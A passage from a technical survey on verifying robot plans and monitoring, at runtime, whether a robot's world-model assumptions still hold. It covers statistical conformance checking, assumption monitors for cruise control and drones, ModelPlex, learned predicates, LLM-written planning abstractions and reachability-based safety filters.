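The inner probability concerns what happens when the robot runs, and the outer one concerns whether the researchers happened to collect misleading data. In a new environment, $1-\gamma$ replaces $1-\alpha$.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot starts at the corner (0, 0) of a square area and must come within 2 units of the point (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps. It fails if it hits one of the barriers at $x = 12$ and $y = 12$. The robot knows its own position but sees the target with random error, which shrinks as the robot gets closer. The researchers used 576 cells and recorded 200 estimates in each.

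With $\alpha$ at 5%, the model guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5). The real robot succeeded every time in four sets of 1,000 runs without any change to the environment. The guarantee is lower because the checker uses the worst value in every interval, and because a cell, like a region of the corridor, includes positions with different outcomes.

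The researchers then shifted the robot's estimates of the target by a fixed amount. In the unchanged environment, the conformance confidence $1-\gamma$ was between 0.65 and 0.78. With shifts of 2.45 to 3 units, it was zero, and the success rate fell from 50.5% at 2.45 units to 2.5% at 3 units.

This separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy. The researchers counted an environment as different only if its measured success rate was clearly below the model's lower limit of 0.58. They left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether those environments still fitted the model. A shift that cut the success rate from 100% to 60% would therefore have been left out, although anyone using the robot would want to know about it.

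### The trade-off between safety and conformance

A smaller $\alpha$ makes the intervals wider, so a new environment is more likely to fit inside them and conformance rises. But wider intervals also let the checker choose worse values, which lowers the guaranteed probability of success. A stronger guarantee therefore comes with a model that is less likely to apply. Collecting more data can narrow the intervals without changing $\alpha$.

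Cell size has a similar effect. With $\alpha$ fixed at 5%, the results were:

| Width of a cell | Guaranteed probability of success | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Smaller cells make the predictions more precise but leave fewer new records in each cell to compare with the model. However, conformance rises again in the last row. The guarantee in that row is much higher than the 0.69 to 0.84 reported earlier for cells of the same size, presumably because the starting point or the noise was different.

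Peper and colleagues calculate a conformance confidence for each cell and report the median, because a few cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median is useful for detecting a changed environment, but it is not the probability that the safety guarantee still holds. A median of 0.78 means that half the cells have a confidence of 0.78 or more, but the other half could fit badly, including the cells next to the barriers. Even the lowest confidence of any cell would overstate confidence in the whole system. If the 576 cells are independent and each one fits with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them fit is only 0.3%.

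In a second experiment, a neural network estimated the position of a simulated car from images, and the car had to reach the top of a hill. The model guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from some starting states. In the reported ones, the car is close to the goal and already moving towards it at or near top speed, so they provide little evidence about harder starts. Peper and colleagues say the main limitation is the model's size, which grows quickly as the cells get smaller. The method also requires knowing the true state each time the robot makes an estimate, which is easy in simulation but takes extra instruments in a house.

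### What each method needs and leaves open

| Method | What it needs | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of soundness (Cui and colleagues) | A detailed model, a mapping and true state constraints | Plans that work in the small model also work in the detailed one | Whether the detailed model is accurate |
| Model checking by hand (Havelund and colleagues) | The code and weeks of expert work | No sequence of events in the model breaks the property | Whether the model left out an error, and anything about later code |
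| Safe learning (Stern and Juba) | Complete records of successful actions | Every accepted plan will work as predicted | Whether the world fits the assumptions, and whether the plan is harmless |
| Statistical checking (Peper and colleagues) | A known controller and many records from each environment | A minimum probability of success, with a stated confidence | The result of any single run, and environments without data |

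None of these methods would reliably have prevented the robot from knocking the book off the table with its elbow. A proof would have revealed the danger only if the detailed model had included the elbow. Safe learning would have accepted the move if the book had stayed on the table every time the move was observed, because "on the table" does not distinguish a book at the edge from one in the middle.

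Enough trials would reveal the problem, but if it rarely causes accidents, the number needed is very large. If a robot completes $n$ independent trials without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the probability of an accident per trial is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an accident. A simulator can run that many, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. The bound also applies only to the kitchen where the trials took place, or to others like it.

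Designers can reduce the number of trials by combining proof with measurement. With the planning framework for the Unitree G1 humanoid, for example, the researchers had to test one assumption about the hand's error instead of every possible plan. But a joint can loosen after the tests, so the robot also has to check this assumption while it works.

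## How can a working robot notice that its model no longer fits?

A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the assumptions of a robot's model while the robot works and reports when one fails. To detect a loose joint, the monitor could compare the hand's commanded and measured positions and report any gap of more than a centimetre. This assumption is easy to monitor because the researchers had already expressed it as a number. Designers leave many other assumptions unstated, or state them only in the input to a model checker, so nothing checks them once the robot starts to move.

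### One description for the checker and the monitor

*Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes generating the monitor from the same description of the environment that the model checker uses. Its example is a cruise control with four true-or-false inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The most cautious environment model lets any of the 16 combinations follow any other, so the checker has to try all 16 every time the program reads its sensors.

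A designer can shorten the check by assuming that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, which removes four combinations. If the designer also assumes that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, ten remain. The researchers made both assumptions in 2018. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tests other assumptions on a cruise control and a simulated Mars rover.

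| Test | Without assumptions | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | 949 states, 18 min 55 s | 355 states, 4 min 45 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

These savings can cause the checker to miss bugs. If the cruise control has a bug that makes it fail when the driver presses both pedals, the program still passes because the checker never tries that combination. The first driver who brakes with one foot while the other is still on the accelerator will trigger the bug.

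The monitor is meant to detect that moment. In the 2021 version, the designer writes three kinds of constraint: one fact can be true only *when* another is, one event must come *before* another, or an action always *causes* a certain fact. A compiler turns these constraints into a *trace expression*, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. One program uses the formula to generate the environment model for the checker. The monitor steps through the same formula while the car is driving and reports a violation if an event occurs that the formula does not allow next. For the constraint that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, the monitor reports a violation if the driver presses the accelerator in unsafe conditions or if conditions become unsafe while the pedal is down.

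To test the monitor, the researchers changed the cruise control so that it never overrides the driver. Roughly, they wanted the car never to stay in unsafe conditions forever without braking. This property is false in the cautious model, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from braking. It is true if the driver accelerates only when it is safe, so the program passed the check under that assumption. The researchers then caused a crash in a motorway simulator by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged the violation of the assumption when the acceleration began, but nothing in the system acted on the log.

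A convenient assumption can exclude ordinary use as well as rare mistakes. The 2021 cruise control assumes that the driver accelerates before the car reaches the speed limit, but the program's main job is to bring the car to that speed by itself. If it does this before the driver has touched the accelerator, the monitor will report a violation, and the checker won't have examined what the program does next.

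Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a violation isn't always dangerous, since pressing both pedals might not cause a crash. They leave separating dangerous violations from acceptable ones to later work. They also have not yet proved that the generated environment model and the trace expression allow the same behaviour, so the method depends on a correct translation between them.

### A jammed mast on Mars

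The simulated rover is a copy of NASA's Curiosity. It patrols four points, opening and closing its arm and its camera mast along the way. The program receives eight facts, which can form 256 combinations, and the checker could finish only after the researchers added nine constraints. Four of these specify that commands to the mast and arm always work. For example, the command to open the mast always opens it.

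The researchers then made the mast fail to open. The monitor was waiting for confirmation that the mast was open, but it reported a violation only when the rover issued its next command, to turn the wheels. The constraint has no deadline, so before that command the monitor could not distinguish a jammed mast from a slow one. The monitor took an average of 0.68 milliseconds per event, so slow computing did not cause the delay.

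A rover taking pictures might miss one photograph because of the delay. A household robot that turns a burner's knob to off and then waits for instructions might not issue another command for an hour. Its monitor needs a time limit, such as two seconds for the flame to go out.

### Missions that fail silently

A robot can complete every step of its plan without achieving what its user wanted. In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues analyse this problem for drones whose controllers are built by *reactive synthesis*. In this technique, a program takes a goal and a simplified description of the world, and builds a controller that will reach the goal as long as the world behaves as described.

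Let $A_{RW}$ be the assumptions about the real world and $G_{RW}$ the real goal, and let $A_D$ and $G_D$ be their simplified, discrete versions. The mission succeeds if all of these implications are true:

$$A_{RW} \Rightarrow A_D \Rightarrow G_D \Rightarrow G_{RW}.$$

Synthesis proves only that the robot will reach the simplified goal if the simplified assumptions hold. The designer assumes that the simplified assumptions hold whenever the real ones do, and that reaching the simplified goal achieves the real one.

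Suppose a drone is searching for a missing person. The real goal is to photograph all the ground, but the map divides the ground into zones, and the simplified goal is to take a picture in each. If a gust tilts the drone as it takes a picture, the picture may miss part of that zone and show part of the next one. The controller still marks the first zone as searched, so the rescuers look elsewhere.

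Gorostiaga and colleagues call it a *silent mission failure* when the drone misses its real goal but a real-world assumption is also false. The designer promised only that the drone would reach its goal if the assumptions held, so the promise has not been broken, and the user cannot tell from the controller's report whether the mission succeeded.

The monitor for the search mission checks the drone for as long as the camera needs to take a picture, which can be several seconds. During that time, the drone must stay close to its target point and tilt by less than 0.0523 radians, or about 3 degrees. The monitor first smooths the sensor readings so that noise does not cause false alarms. Its height test is weak because it requires only that the drone be above the ground, even though a lower drone photographs a smaller area. The monitor also checks whether the drone has entered a no-fly zone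 and, if so, how far.

The researchers flew a real Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 carrying a small computer that logged the flight. After the drone landed, they ran the monitor on the log to check whether it had entered a no-fly zone. The analysis used a constant 13.4 megabytes of memory. A check made after landing can't prevent anything during the flight, but a search team that learns of a bad picture can send the drone back.

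In a second mission, which they only simulated, the monitor worked during the flight. A fixed-wing aircraft patrolled three locations, A, B and C, while the monitor repeatedly predicted its path from its position, its speed and the wind. The controller responded to the predictions as follows:

- If the aircraft would pass too far from the centre of a location, it tried that location again.
- If it would miss the location completely, it went on to the next one.
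- If it would drift too far from its planned path, it abandoned the mission.

The researchers gradually increased the wind. On the second trip from A to B, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, and the system calculated new paths until it found one that would reach B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong and the aircraft turned back to its launch point. The predictions gave the controller time to act, but they came from another simplified model, which describes the flight in two dimensions. The monitor corrected one number in that model during the flight, but the model can still be wrong in other ways.

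### Deriving the test from a proof

In these examples, a designer decides which assumptions to monitor and may forget one. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) avoids this by deriving the test from a model that a theorem prover has already verified. The safety proof applies to the robot if its behaviour fits the model, but not otherwise. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) gives the example of a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and proving it again would not make any car safer, because the model would still describe a ball.

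A braking robot in *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows how the test works. The robot drives towards a wall at distance $d$, and the safety constraint is $d \ge 0$. Its top speed is $V$, and it chooses a new speed $v$ at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. If $d \ge \varepsilon V$, it may choose any speed from 0 to $V$. Otherwise it must stop, which the model treats as immediate. This rule is provably safe because the robot covers at most $\varepsilon V$ before its next decision. If $d$ is at least that large, it can't fall below 0 in that time. If $d$ is smaller, the robot stops and $d$ no longer changes.

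ModelPlex turns the model into a test on pairs of successive measurements. Let $x$ stand for the old values, $x^+$ for the new ones and $\alpha$ for one cycle of the model. The new values fit the model if

$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x = x^+),$$

which means that at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. Evaluating this formula directly could require solving differential equations while the robot is driving. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it beforehand, and the arithmetic that remains is the monitor. For the braking robot, if $d^+$ is the distance measured after time $t$, there are two tests:

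$$\text{Command: } v = 0 \;\text{ or }\; (d \ge \varepsilon V \text{ and } 0 \le v \le V)$$

$$\text{Movement: } d^+ = d - vt \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le t \le \varepsilon$$

If the robot's top speed is 0.5 metres per second and it makes a decision every 0.2 seconds, it needs at least 10 cm of space to keep driving.

| Distance | Speed chosen | Distance 0.2 s later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.5 m/s | 20 cm | Passes both tests |
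| 20 cm | 0.5 m/s | 8 cm | Fails the movement test, because the model predicts 10 cm |
| 8 cm | 0.3 m/s | | Fails the command test, so the robot stops instead |

In the second row, the robot covered 12 cm instead of 10, perhaps because the floor slopes. It had not hit anything, so a monitor that checked only the safety constraint would not have raised an alarm. Such a monitor detects a collision only after it happens, so Mitsch and Platzer test the transition. The third row is a false alarm. At 0.3 metres per second the robot would have covered just 6 cm, but the verified rule uses only the top speed.

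The movement test can still come too late. If the robot is 11 cm from the wall on the same slope, the rule allows it to drive at full speed, and it covers those 11 cm and hits the wall before the next measurement. ModelPlex therefore includes a third test, which checks in advance whether a deviation of limited size could make the next state unsafe. If the real speed can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.1 metres per second, the robot needs 12 cm of space to keep driving. The guarantee depends on knowing this limit, because no margin is enough if the deviation can be of any size. Without a known limit, the monitor still detects deviations at each measurement, but the robot can only try to reduce the damage.

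A real sensor never gives exactly the predicted distance, so a practical monitor needs some tolerance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state, and detects violations from their physical effects. Computers also round numbers, which could let a bad transition pass. The VeriPhy system of Bohrer and colleagues calculates with intervals that contain the exact values, and accepts a command only if the test is certain to be true. It then translates the monitor into machine code, with a proof that the translation preserves the safety result.

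A monitor can reveal that a verified model was wrong from the start. Platzer proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell, assuming it loses no energy when it bounces. Every real ball loses some energy, so it fails the monitor's test at its first bounce. The false assumption is harmless here because a ball that loses energy bounces lower, so the safety property is still true.

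### What should the robot do after a mismatch?

If a monitor finds a violation during testing, the designer can correct the assumption and verify the program again. If it finds one during use, the robot has to respond immediately. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the robot could hand control to a person, switch to a failsafe system, or work out whether the present situation is safe.

The easiest case is a bad command from the controller. The model still fits the world, so the robot can replace the command with one that the proof covers. This is a form of *runtime enforcement*. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) is about runtime enforcement in systems that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous movement.

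A failed movement test is harder to deal with, because the proof that the fallback is safe usually relies on the same model. The braking robot's fallback is to stop, which is safe in the model because the distance then stays the same, but on a wet floor the robot may slide. Designers therefore have to check which assumptions a fallback shares with the plan it replaces, and leave extra margin for errors in those assumptions.

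Once the robot is safe, it can plan again. Replanning works if the model can represent what has changed, such as a stronger wind. But if the model describes an action wrongly, the planner may choose the same failing action again. In the kitchen, a robot could keep turning a burner's broken knob forever, because in its model turning the knob puts out the flame.

*Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, describes a robot that corrects its descriptions of what its actions do. It logs its latest actions and the changes it observes after each one. Each action has a failure threshold. When an action's recent failures reach its threshold, the robot replaces the action's listed effects with the ones it has been observing, and a planner repairs any plan that uses the action.

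In their example, a robot patrols four points numbered 0 to 3. An obstacle appears between points 0 and 1, and each attempt to get around it leaves the robot at point 3. After four failures, the robot changes its description of "move from 0 to 1" so that the expected result is point 3. To get from point 0 to point 1, the planner then uses "move from 0 to 1" followed by "move from 3 to 1".

If the failures have different results, the robot gives more weight to recent ones. Suppose the first two failures left it at point 3 and the last two left it at point 0. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, ending at point 3 scores 3 and staying at point 0 scores 7, so the new description is that the move changes nothing.

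This rule helps a robot finish its patrol, but it makes the model unsound, because the robot has seen two results and its new description allows only one. If there are stairs near point 3, a check against the corrected model will miss the danger. A sound correction would list both results, though the planner would then find fewer plans that are certain to work.

Stringer and colleagues tested the method with a robot that moved between five points, where one move ended at the wrong point. The four moves in the robot's original plan were always available. When each other move had a 10% chance of being available, the robot repaired its plan in 3 of 10 runs. When the chance was 50% or more, it succeeded in 9 or 10. The experiment did not test whether the repaired plans were safe. A repaired plan has to be verified again, and the researchers say their model checker is usually very slow, so a robot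 that needs a new plan quickly may not be able to wait.

The method also assumes that the robot perceives the results of its actions correctly. A robot with a faulty position sensor would replace correct descriptions with wrong ones, and its plans would get worse.

### When the observations come from a neural network

Many robots estimate their position using a neural network that interprets camera images. Nobody can list every image the network might receive, so it is hard to prove that its estimates are accurate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Their case study is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to stay on a taxiway.

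They leave the camera and the network out of the model and calculate the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Suppose the corridor robot moves forward two cells whenever its network reports Left or Middle, and stands still when the network reports Right. Moving forward leads to the stairs only from cells 7 and 8, so the network must report Right in those two cells. Mistakes in other cells don't violate this constraint. Developers can use such a requirement to train and test the network.

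A monitor on the working robot usually can't check this requirement directly, because it has no access to the robot's true cell. If that were available, the robot would not need the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate an assumption that mentions only the network's outputs. If the robot starts in cell 0, 1 or 2, it is in cell 6, 7 or 8 after three reports of Left or Middle. A fourth such report would send it down the stairs from cell 7 or 8, so the monitor has to stop the robot there, even though a robot that started in cell 0 is only in cell 6 and could have made one more safe move.

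The researchers prove that hiding information from the monitor can only make the assumption stricter. If the corridor robot might start anywhere from cell 0 to cell 8, the monitor has to block the first report of Left or Middle, and the robot never moves. In some systems, no sequence of outputs is certain to be safe. The researchers therefore use the network's measured error rates to estimate how often the monitor would intervene.

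This kind of monitor detects dangerous sequences of reports, not all wrong ones. If the network reports Right in cell 0, the robot stands still, and the monitor correctly lets the mistake pass. The calculation also relies on the robot moving exactly two cells at a time. If it rolls further on a slope, three reports may already be too many. Another sensor, such as a counter on the wheels, would have to check the distance.

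### What a monitor cannot notice

A monitor receives sensor readings, or facts that other software has extracted from them. In the Cruise collision, a monitor that read only the software's list of people and vehicles would not have detected a problem, because the woman under the taxi was not on that list.

An accurate report can also come too late. A monitor with a view of the table could report the fallen book at once, but if the robot's elbow hits the pan of hot oil, the report comes after the oil has spilled.

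Some harms produce no mismatch with the model. If the robot puts the hot pizza down next to a child, the pizza is on the plate and the gripper is empty, as the model predicts. The monitor therefore reports nothing, even if the child touches the pizza.

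## What changes when the model or the controller is learned?

A monitor can't report a burn if the robot's model has no predicate for heat or a child. In most methods so far, a person had to choose the predicates. Even safe learning, which infers preconditions from successful actions, starts from a fixed list of facts about the kitchen. Newer systems invent their own predicates or have a language model write the planning model. Many robots also learn their movements from demonstrations, so nobody can tell what an action will do by reading the controller.

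### Predicates that a robot invents

Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, start with a robot that has skills such as "pick up" and "stack" but no description of them. The robot can try a skill and observe whether it succeeded, but it doesn't know beforehand when the skill will work. Their system repeats three steps:

1. A language model proposes sequences of skills, and the robot carries one out. The system selects sequences that should produce a suitable mix of successes and failures, and that contain pairs of skills the robot has rarely tried in a row.
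2. If the current predicates cannot explain the results, the system adds a new one.
3. The system groups the successful attempts that had the same effects. Anything about the skill's objects that was true before every attempt in a group becomes a precondition.

Two kinds of conflict lead to a new predicate. Let $I$ be the set of states from which a skill really succeeds, and $\Phi$ the set from which the model predicts success. The first conflict is a success from $s_1$ and a failure from $s_2$ that the model cannot tell apart:

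$$s_1 \in I, \quad s_2 \notin I, \quad \text{but } s_1, s_2 \in \Phi.$$

For example, the robot may have stacked a cup on a plate once and failed another time because its gripper was empty. GPT-5 receives images of both attempts and proposes a predicate that distinguishes them, such as "the robot is holding the cup". The other conflict occurs when a success and a failure change exactly the same predicates, so the model cannot represent what the success achieved. GPT-5 also labels each predicate as true or false in each image. The system keeps a new predicate only if it helps to explain all the attempts so far.

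Yang and colleagues call a model *correct* if $\Phi = I$ for every skill and the model correctly identifies which states count as success. They prove that a correct model is sound, meaning here that every abstract plan predicts its real outcome, and complete, meaning that every workable sequence of skills has an abstract plan. The soundness result does not cover plans in which two descriptions of the same skill apply at once and predict different effects.

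The robot has no way to confirm that its model is correct. Once it has resolved every conflict, the model agrees with all the attempts it has seen, and the paper proves that the remaining error shrinks as the robot explores. In the simplest version of the bound, the robot chooses from a finite set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible models. After $K$ episodes of exploration, its average error is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least

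$$1 - |\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-K\epsilon}.$$

With a million possible models and both limits at 5%, this takes 337 episodes. The proof assumes GPT-5 always labels the predicates correctly. It also averages the error over situations the robot met while exploring, so a rare but dangerous mistake can remain.

The researchers tested the system in a simulated kitchen with 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and 10 that are impossible.

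| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| A language model that chooses each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| SkillWrapper with random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The impossible problems test soundness, because a sound model contains no plan for solving them. But a model that contains hardly any plans can also pass, as the last row shows.

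Yang and colleagues trained the system on a real arm with five skills, using three small setups, and then tested it with all the objects together. It recognised that a problem was impossible in only 10 of 15 attempts. In the other five, it produced a plan for something the robot could not do. Mistakes in reading the images are a likely cause, since the proofs assume there are none.

Unlike safe learning, SkillWrapper requires failures, because the robot can only find out when a skill fails by letting it fail. That is acceptable with a plastic cup but not with a pan of hot oil. The system also adds predicates only to explain whether skills succeed, so its model can omit harmful side effects that don't affect any skill's success. If the robot's elbow knocks a book off the table on the way to the pizza, "pick up the pizza" still succeeds, and the system won't add a predicate for the book's location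 unless another skill needs the book to be on the table. Yang and colleagues observed that most new predicates came from preconditions, because an effect usually needs a predicate only when another skill depends on it.

### Abstractions written by language models

A language model can also write the simplified model directly. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) gave GPT-4o a detailed planning model in PDDL and a sentence explaining what to simplify. They ran each of 35 examples five times. Human experts scored how many of the necessary changes GPT-4o made correctly.

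| Task | Example | Average score, from the worst example to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a detail | Drop the view from the description of a hotel room | 97% to 100% |
| Merge alternative actions | "Book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 87% to 100% |
| Merge a sequence of actions | "Enter username" and "enter password" become "log in" | 48% to 100% |
| Merge alternative sequences | Two ways to hold a workshop become "deliver the workshop" | 44% to 70% |

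The researchers used two programs as well as the experts. VAL, a plan validator, checked for syntax errors, and the planner Fast Downward tried to find a plan in the new model. Neither program can show that the model is sound. If GPT-4o leaves out the requirement for a valid password when logging in, the syntax is still correct and a plan becomes easier to find.

The experts compared each result with a sound abstraction that a person had written, but their scores are averages over the parts of a model. A model with 95% of its parts right is unsound if the missing 5% includes a precondition that keeps people safe. So the study doesn't establish how often the abstractions were sound. Banihashemi and colleagues did not formally verify soundness or ask GPT-4o for the refinement mapping that a proof of soundness needs. They also found that GPT-4o's explanation sometimes did not match the model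 it had written, so a person who reviews only the explanation could approve the wrong model.

Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, added automatic debugging. They asked four language models for small models that cover a whole class of problems by counting things, like the earlier one that counts the blocks above block A. A program then ran four checks:

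1. Does the small model have a solution?
2. Does that solution work in the small model's version of each training problem?
3. Can the program turn each abstract action into a real one?
4. Do the real actions reach the goal?

Whenever a check failed, the program sent a description of the error to the language model, which could try again up to ten times. The researchers tested the result on ten new problems in each of seven domains. Debugging raised the share that GPT-5.2 solved from 23% to 61%, averaged over the domains. It solved every test problem in three domains and none in two. In one of those two, a person collects spanners along a one-way corridor, but GPT-5.2 often treated the links between places as two-way. A robot with this mistake in its model would plan as if it could go back for things it could no longer reach.

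A model can yield solutions to every test problem and still be unsound. Cui and colleagues call a model *approximately sound* relative to a finite set of problems if it is a sound abstraction of those problems. Its solutions are then certain to work on problems in the set, but may fail on any other. Suppose a designer checks the corridor robot's plan "go forward three times" from cells 0, 1 and 2. The robot ends in cell 6, 7 or 8, so the plan is safe from all three starting points, but from cell 3 it sends the robot down the stairs.

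The debugging program checks even less than this definition requires. It follows one plan for each training problem and stops when the plan reaches the goal, so it never examines the states that the plan avoids. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the models are correct. But the 2022 program that proves small models sound could in principle check the ones written by language models, if they fit its format, because a proof of soundness does not depend on where the model came from.

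Some systems use a second learned model to check plans made with the first. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns abstract rules with probabilities from its own random exploration. A planner uses these rules to propose plans, and a neural network predicts where the objects will end up. If the prediction is close enough to the goal, the robot accepts the plan. Otherwise it tries the next one, and if none passes, it searches with the network alone. This check can catch errors caused by the rules' simplifications, because the network works with exact positions. But the rules and the network learn from the same data, so an event that never happened during exploration is missing from both. The check also compares only the final positions with the goal, so a plan can pass even if an object hits somebody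 on the way.

### Three questions about a robot with learned parts

Quartey's thesis, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), divides the problem of relying on such robots into three questions and, for each, describes a system that Quartey developed with several colleagues.

| Question | System | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot understand the request? | LIMP | 150 instructions in five real environments |
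| Did its actions have the intended effects? | PACTS | Three simulated tasks and a demonstration on a real arm |
| Does its internal world still match reality? | REALM | Two instructions in a scanned garden, with simulated movements |

LIMP translates an instruction into temporal logic. In one example, the instruction is to carry a green plush toy to a nearby whiteboard while watching out for another robot in front of the toy. A language model writes a formula that requires the robot to pick up the toy, take it to the whiteboard and stay away from the other robot. Vision-language models find the objects in images that the robot took earlier, and a spatial test selects the toy and whiteboard that fit the description. The planner then treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle. Before the robot moves, a person can read the interpretation in English and correct it.

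Without such corrections, LIMP produced successful plans for about 118 of the 150 instructions, compared with about 95 for a system that has a language model list the steps. The difference came from instructions with strict rules about order or things to avoid. When these also contained detailed spatial descriptions, LIMP succeeded on 79% and the other system on 38%. LIMP did worse on vague requests, such as putting a fruit the speaker would like on the sofa, succeeding on 76% of them compared with the other system's 96%.

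The planner's guarantee applies to the formula, which may differ from what the person meant. LIMP interprets "left of" and "in front of" from the origin of its map. If the speaker is facing the other way, left and right are reversed, and the planner may correctly prove that the robot will avoid the wrong object.

PACTS deals with learned movements. An ordinary learned skill produces a series of motor commands $x$ from the robot's observations $o$. PACTS also produces a series $z$ of predictions about which predicates will be true at each step, so that a planner can use the skill. Two separate networks would sample from

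$$p(x \mid o)\,p(z \mid o),$$

whereas PACTS learns the joint distribution $p(x, z \mid o)$. The difference matters when there are several ways to act. Suppose a robot is equally likely to push a block to the left or to the right. Separate networks would choose the direction and the prediction independently, so half the time the robot would push the block one way and predict that it had gone the other.

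In a simulated task, a robot had to open a barrier and push two blocks through it. The best version of PACTS achieved the full reward in all seven runs and predicted the predicates correctly 94% of the time. Separate networks had an average reward of 0.83 and an accuracy of 79%. When the researchers closed the barrier while the robot was pushing a block, the predicted predicates changed, and the planner had the robot open the barrier again. On two more realistic simulated tasks, in a kitchen and at a coffee machine, PACTS did not consistently beat separate networks. One version scored 0.96 against their 0.93, and another scored 0.91 against their 0.99.

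PACTS predicts the effect of an action before the robot observes the result. The next prediction uses a new image, which may reveal a failure, but it is still a prediction. If the network has learned that turning the knob puts out the burner, it may predict that the burner is off while the flame is still visible. Quartey says that the predictions are not independent measurements of success. For a burner, the robot needs a separate sensor whose reading does not depend on the skill's intended effect.

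REALM updates the robot's map after each task. The map is three-dimensional and made of about six million small coloured blobs. In the experiment, a robot has to move a blue ball from under a garden table to a potted conifer, and then put it on the table. A robot that kept the original map would look for the ball under the table when it started the second task. REALM moves the ball's 254 blobs to where the plan should have left it, and an image-generation model fills in the ground that the ball had covered. An earlier selection method chose 724 blobs, 470 of them centred outside the box around the ball, so it would have moved parts of the table and ground along with the ball.

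For the second instruction, the system found the ball within 2 cm of its predicted position and 3.7 metres from where the ball had started. This shows that the robot can plan from the updated map. But the movements were simulated and the new images were synthetic, so the system found the ball where the system had drawn it. The experiment therefore leaves the third question open. REALM also restores the ball's planned position after processing the images, so the images can change the ball's colours but not its position. If a real ball had rolled into the road, the map would still show it beside the conifer. Quartey notes that in physical use, observations would have to correct such predictions.

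### Safety filters in a learned world model

Another approach adds a *safety filter*, which checks each of the learned controller's actions just before the robot takes it and replaces only those that would make an accident unavoidable. The filter needs the *unsafe set*, which contains every state from which the robot will fail whatever it does.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, calculates this set. A designer first chooses a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in states where a failure has already happened. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the safety value of a state is

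$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

The value $V(s)$ is the worst margin the robot will meet from state $s$ onward if it always takes the safest action. The unsafe set contains the states where $V(s) < 0$.

Suppose a trolley is rolling towards the stairs and can reduce its speed by one cell per step before each move. If it is one cell away from the stairs and moving at two cells per step, braking reduces its speed to one, and it still rolls onto them. This state is in the unsafe set even though the trolley has not reached the stairs yet. If the trolley is two cells away at the same speed, it can stop after one more cell, so that state is safe.

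For a trolley, $\ell$ can be the distance to the stairs minus half a cell. Nobody knows how to write such a function for spilling sweets from a bag, or an equation for how the bag moves. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learn both the function and the motion from camera images. Their world model is a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change $z$. A classifier trained on images that people have labelled as failures replaces $\ell$. The robot then computes $V$ by trial and error inside the world model, without spilling real sweets.

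While the robot works, the world model predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If the value of that state is above a small margin, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the safest action according to the filter.

The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could calculate the true unsafe set. The filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states as safe. They chose 250 starting points from which a perfect driver could avoid the obstacle, and when the filter drove, the car avoided it from 240 of them. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, the filter reduced accidents from 36% to 20% of 50 attempts.

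The task on a real arm was to handle an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. The filter blocked the movement when a person operating the arm by remote control tried to jerk the bag up by its closed end, but did not interfere when the person held the open end.

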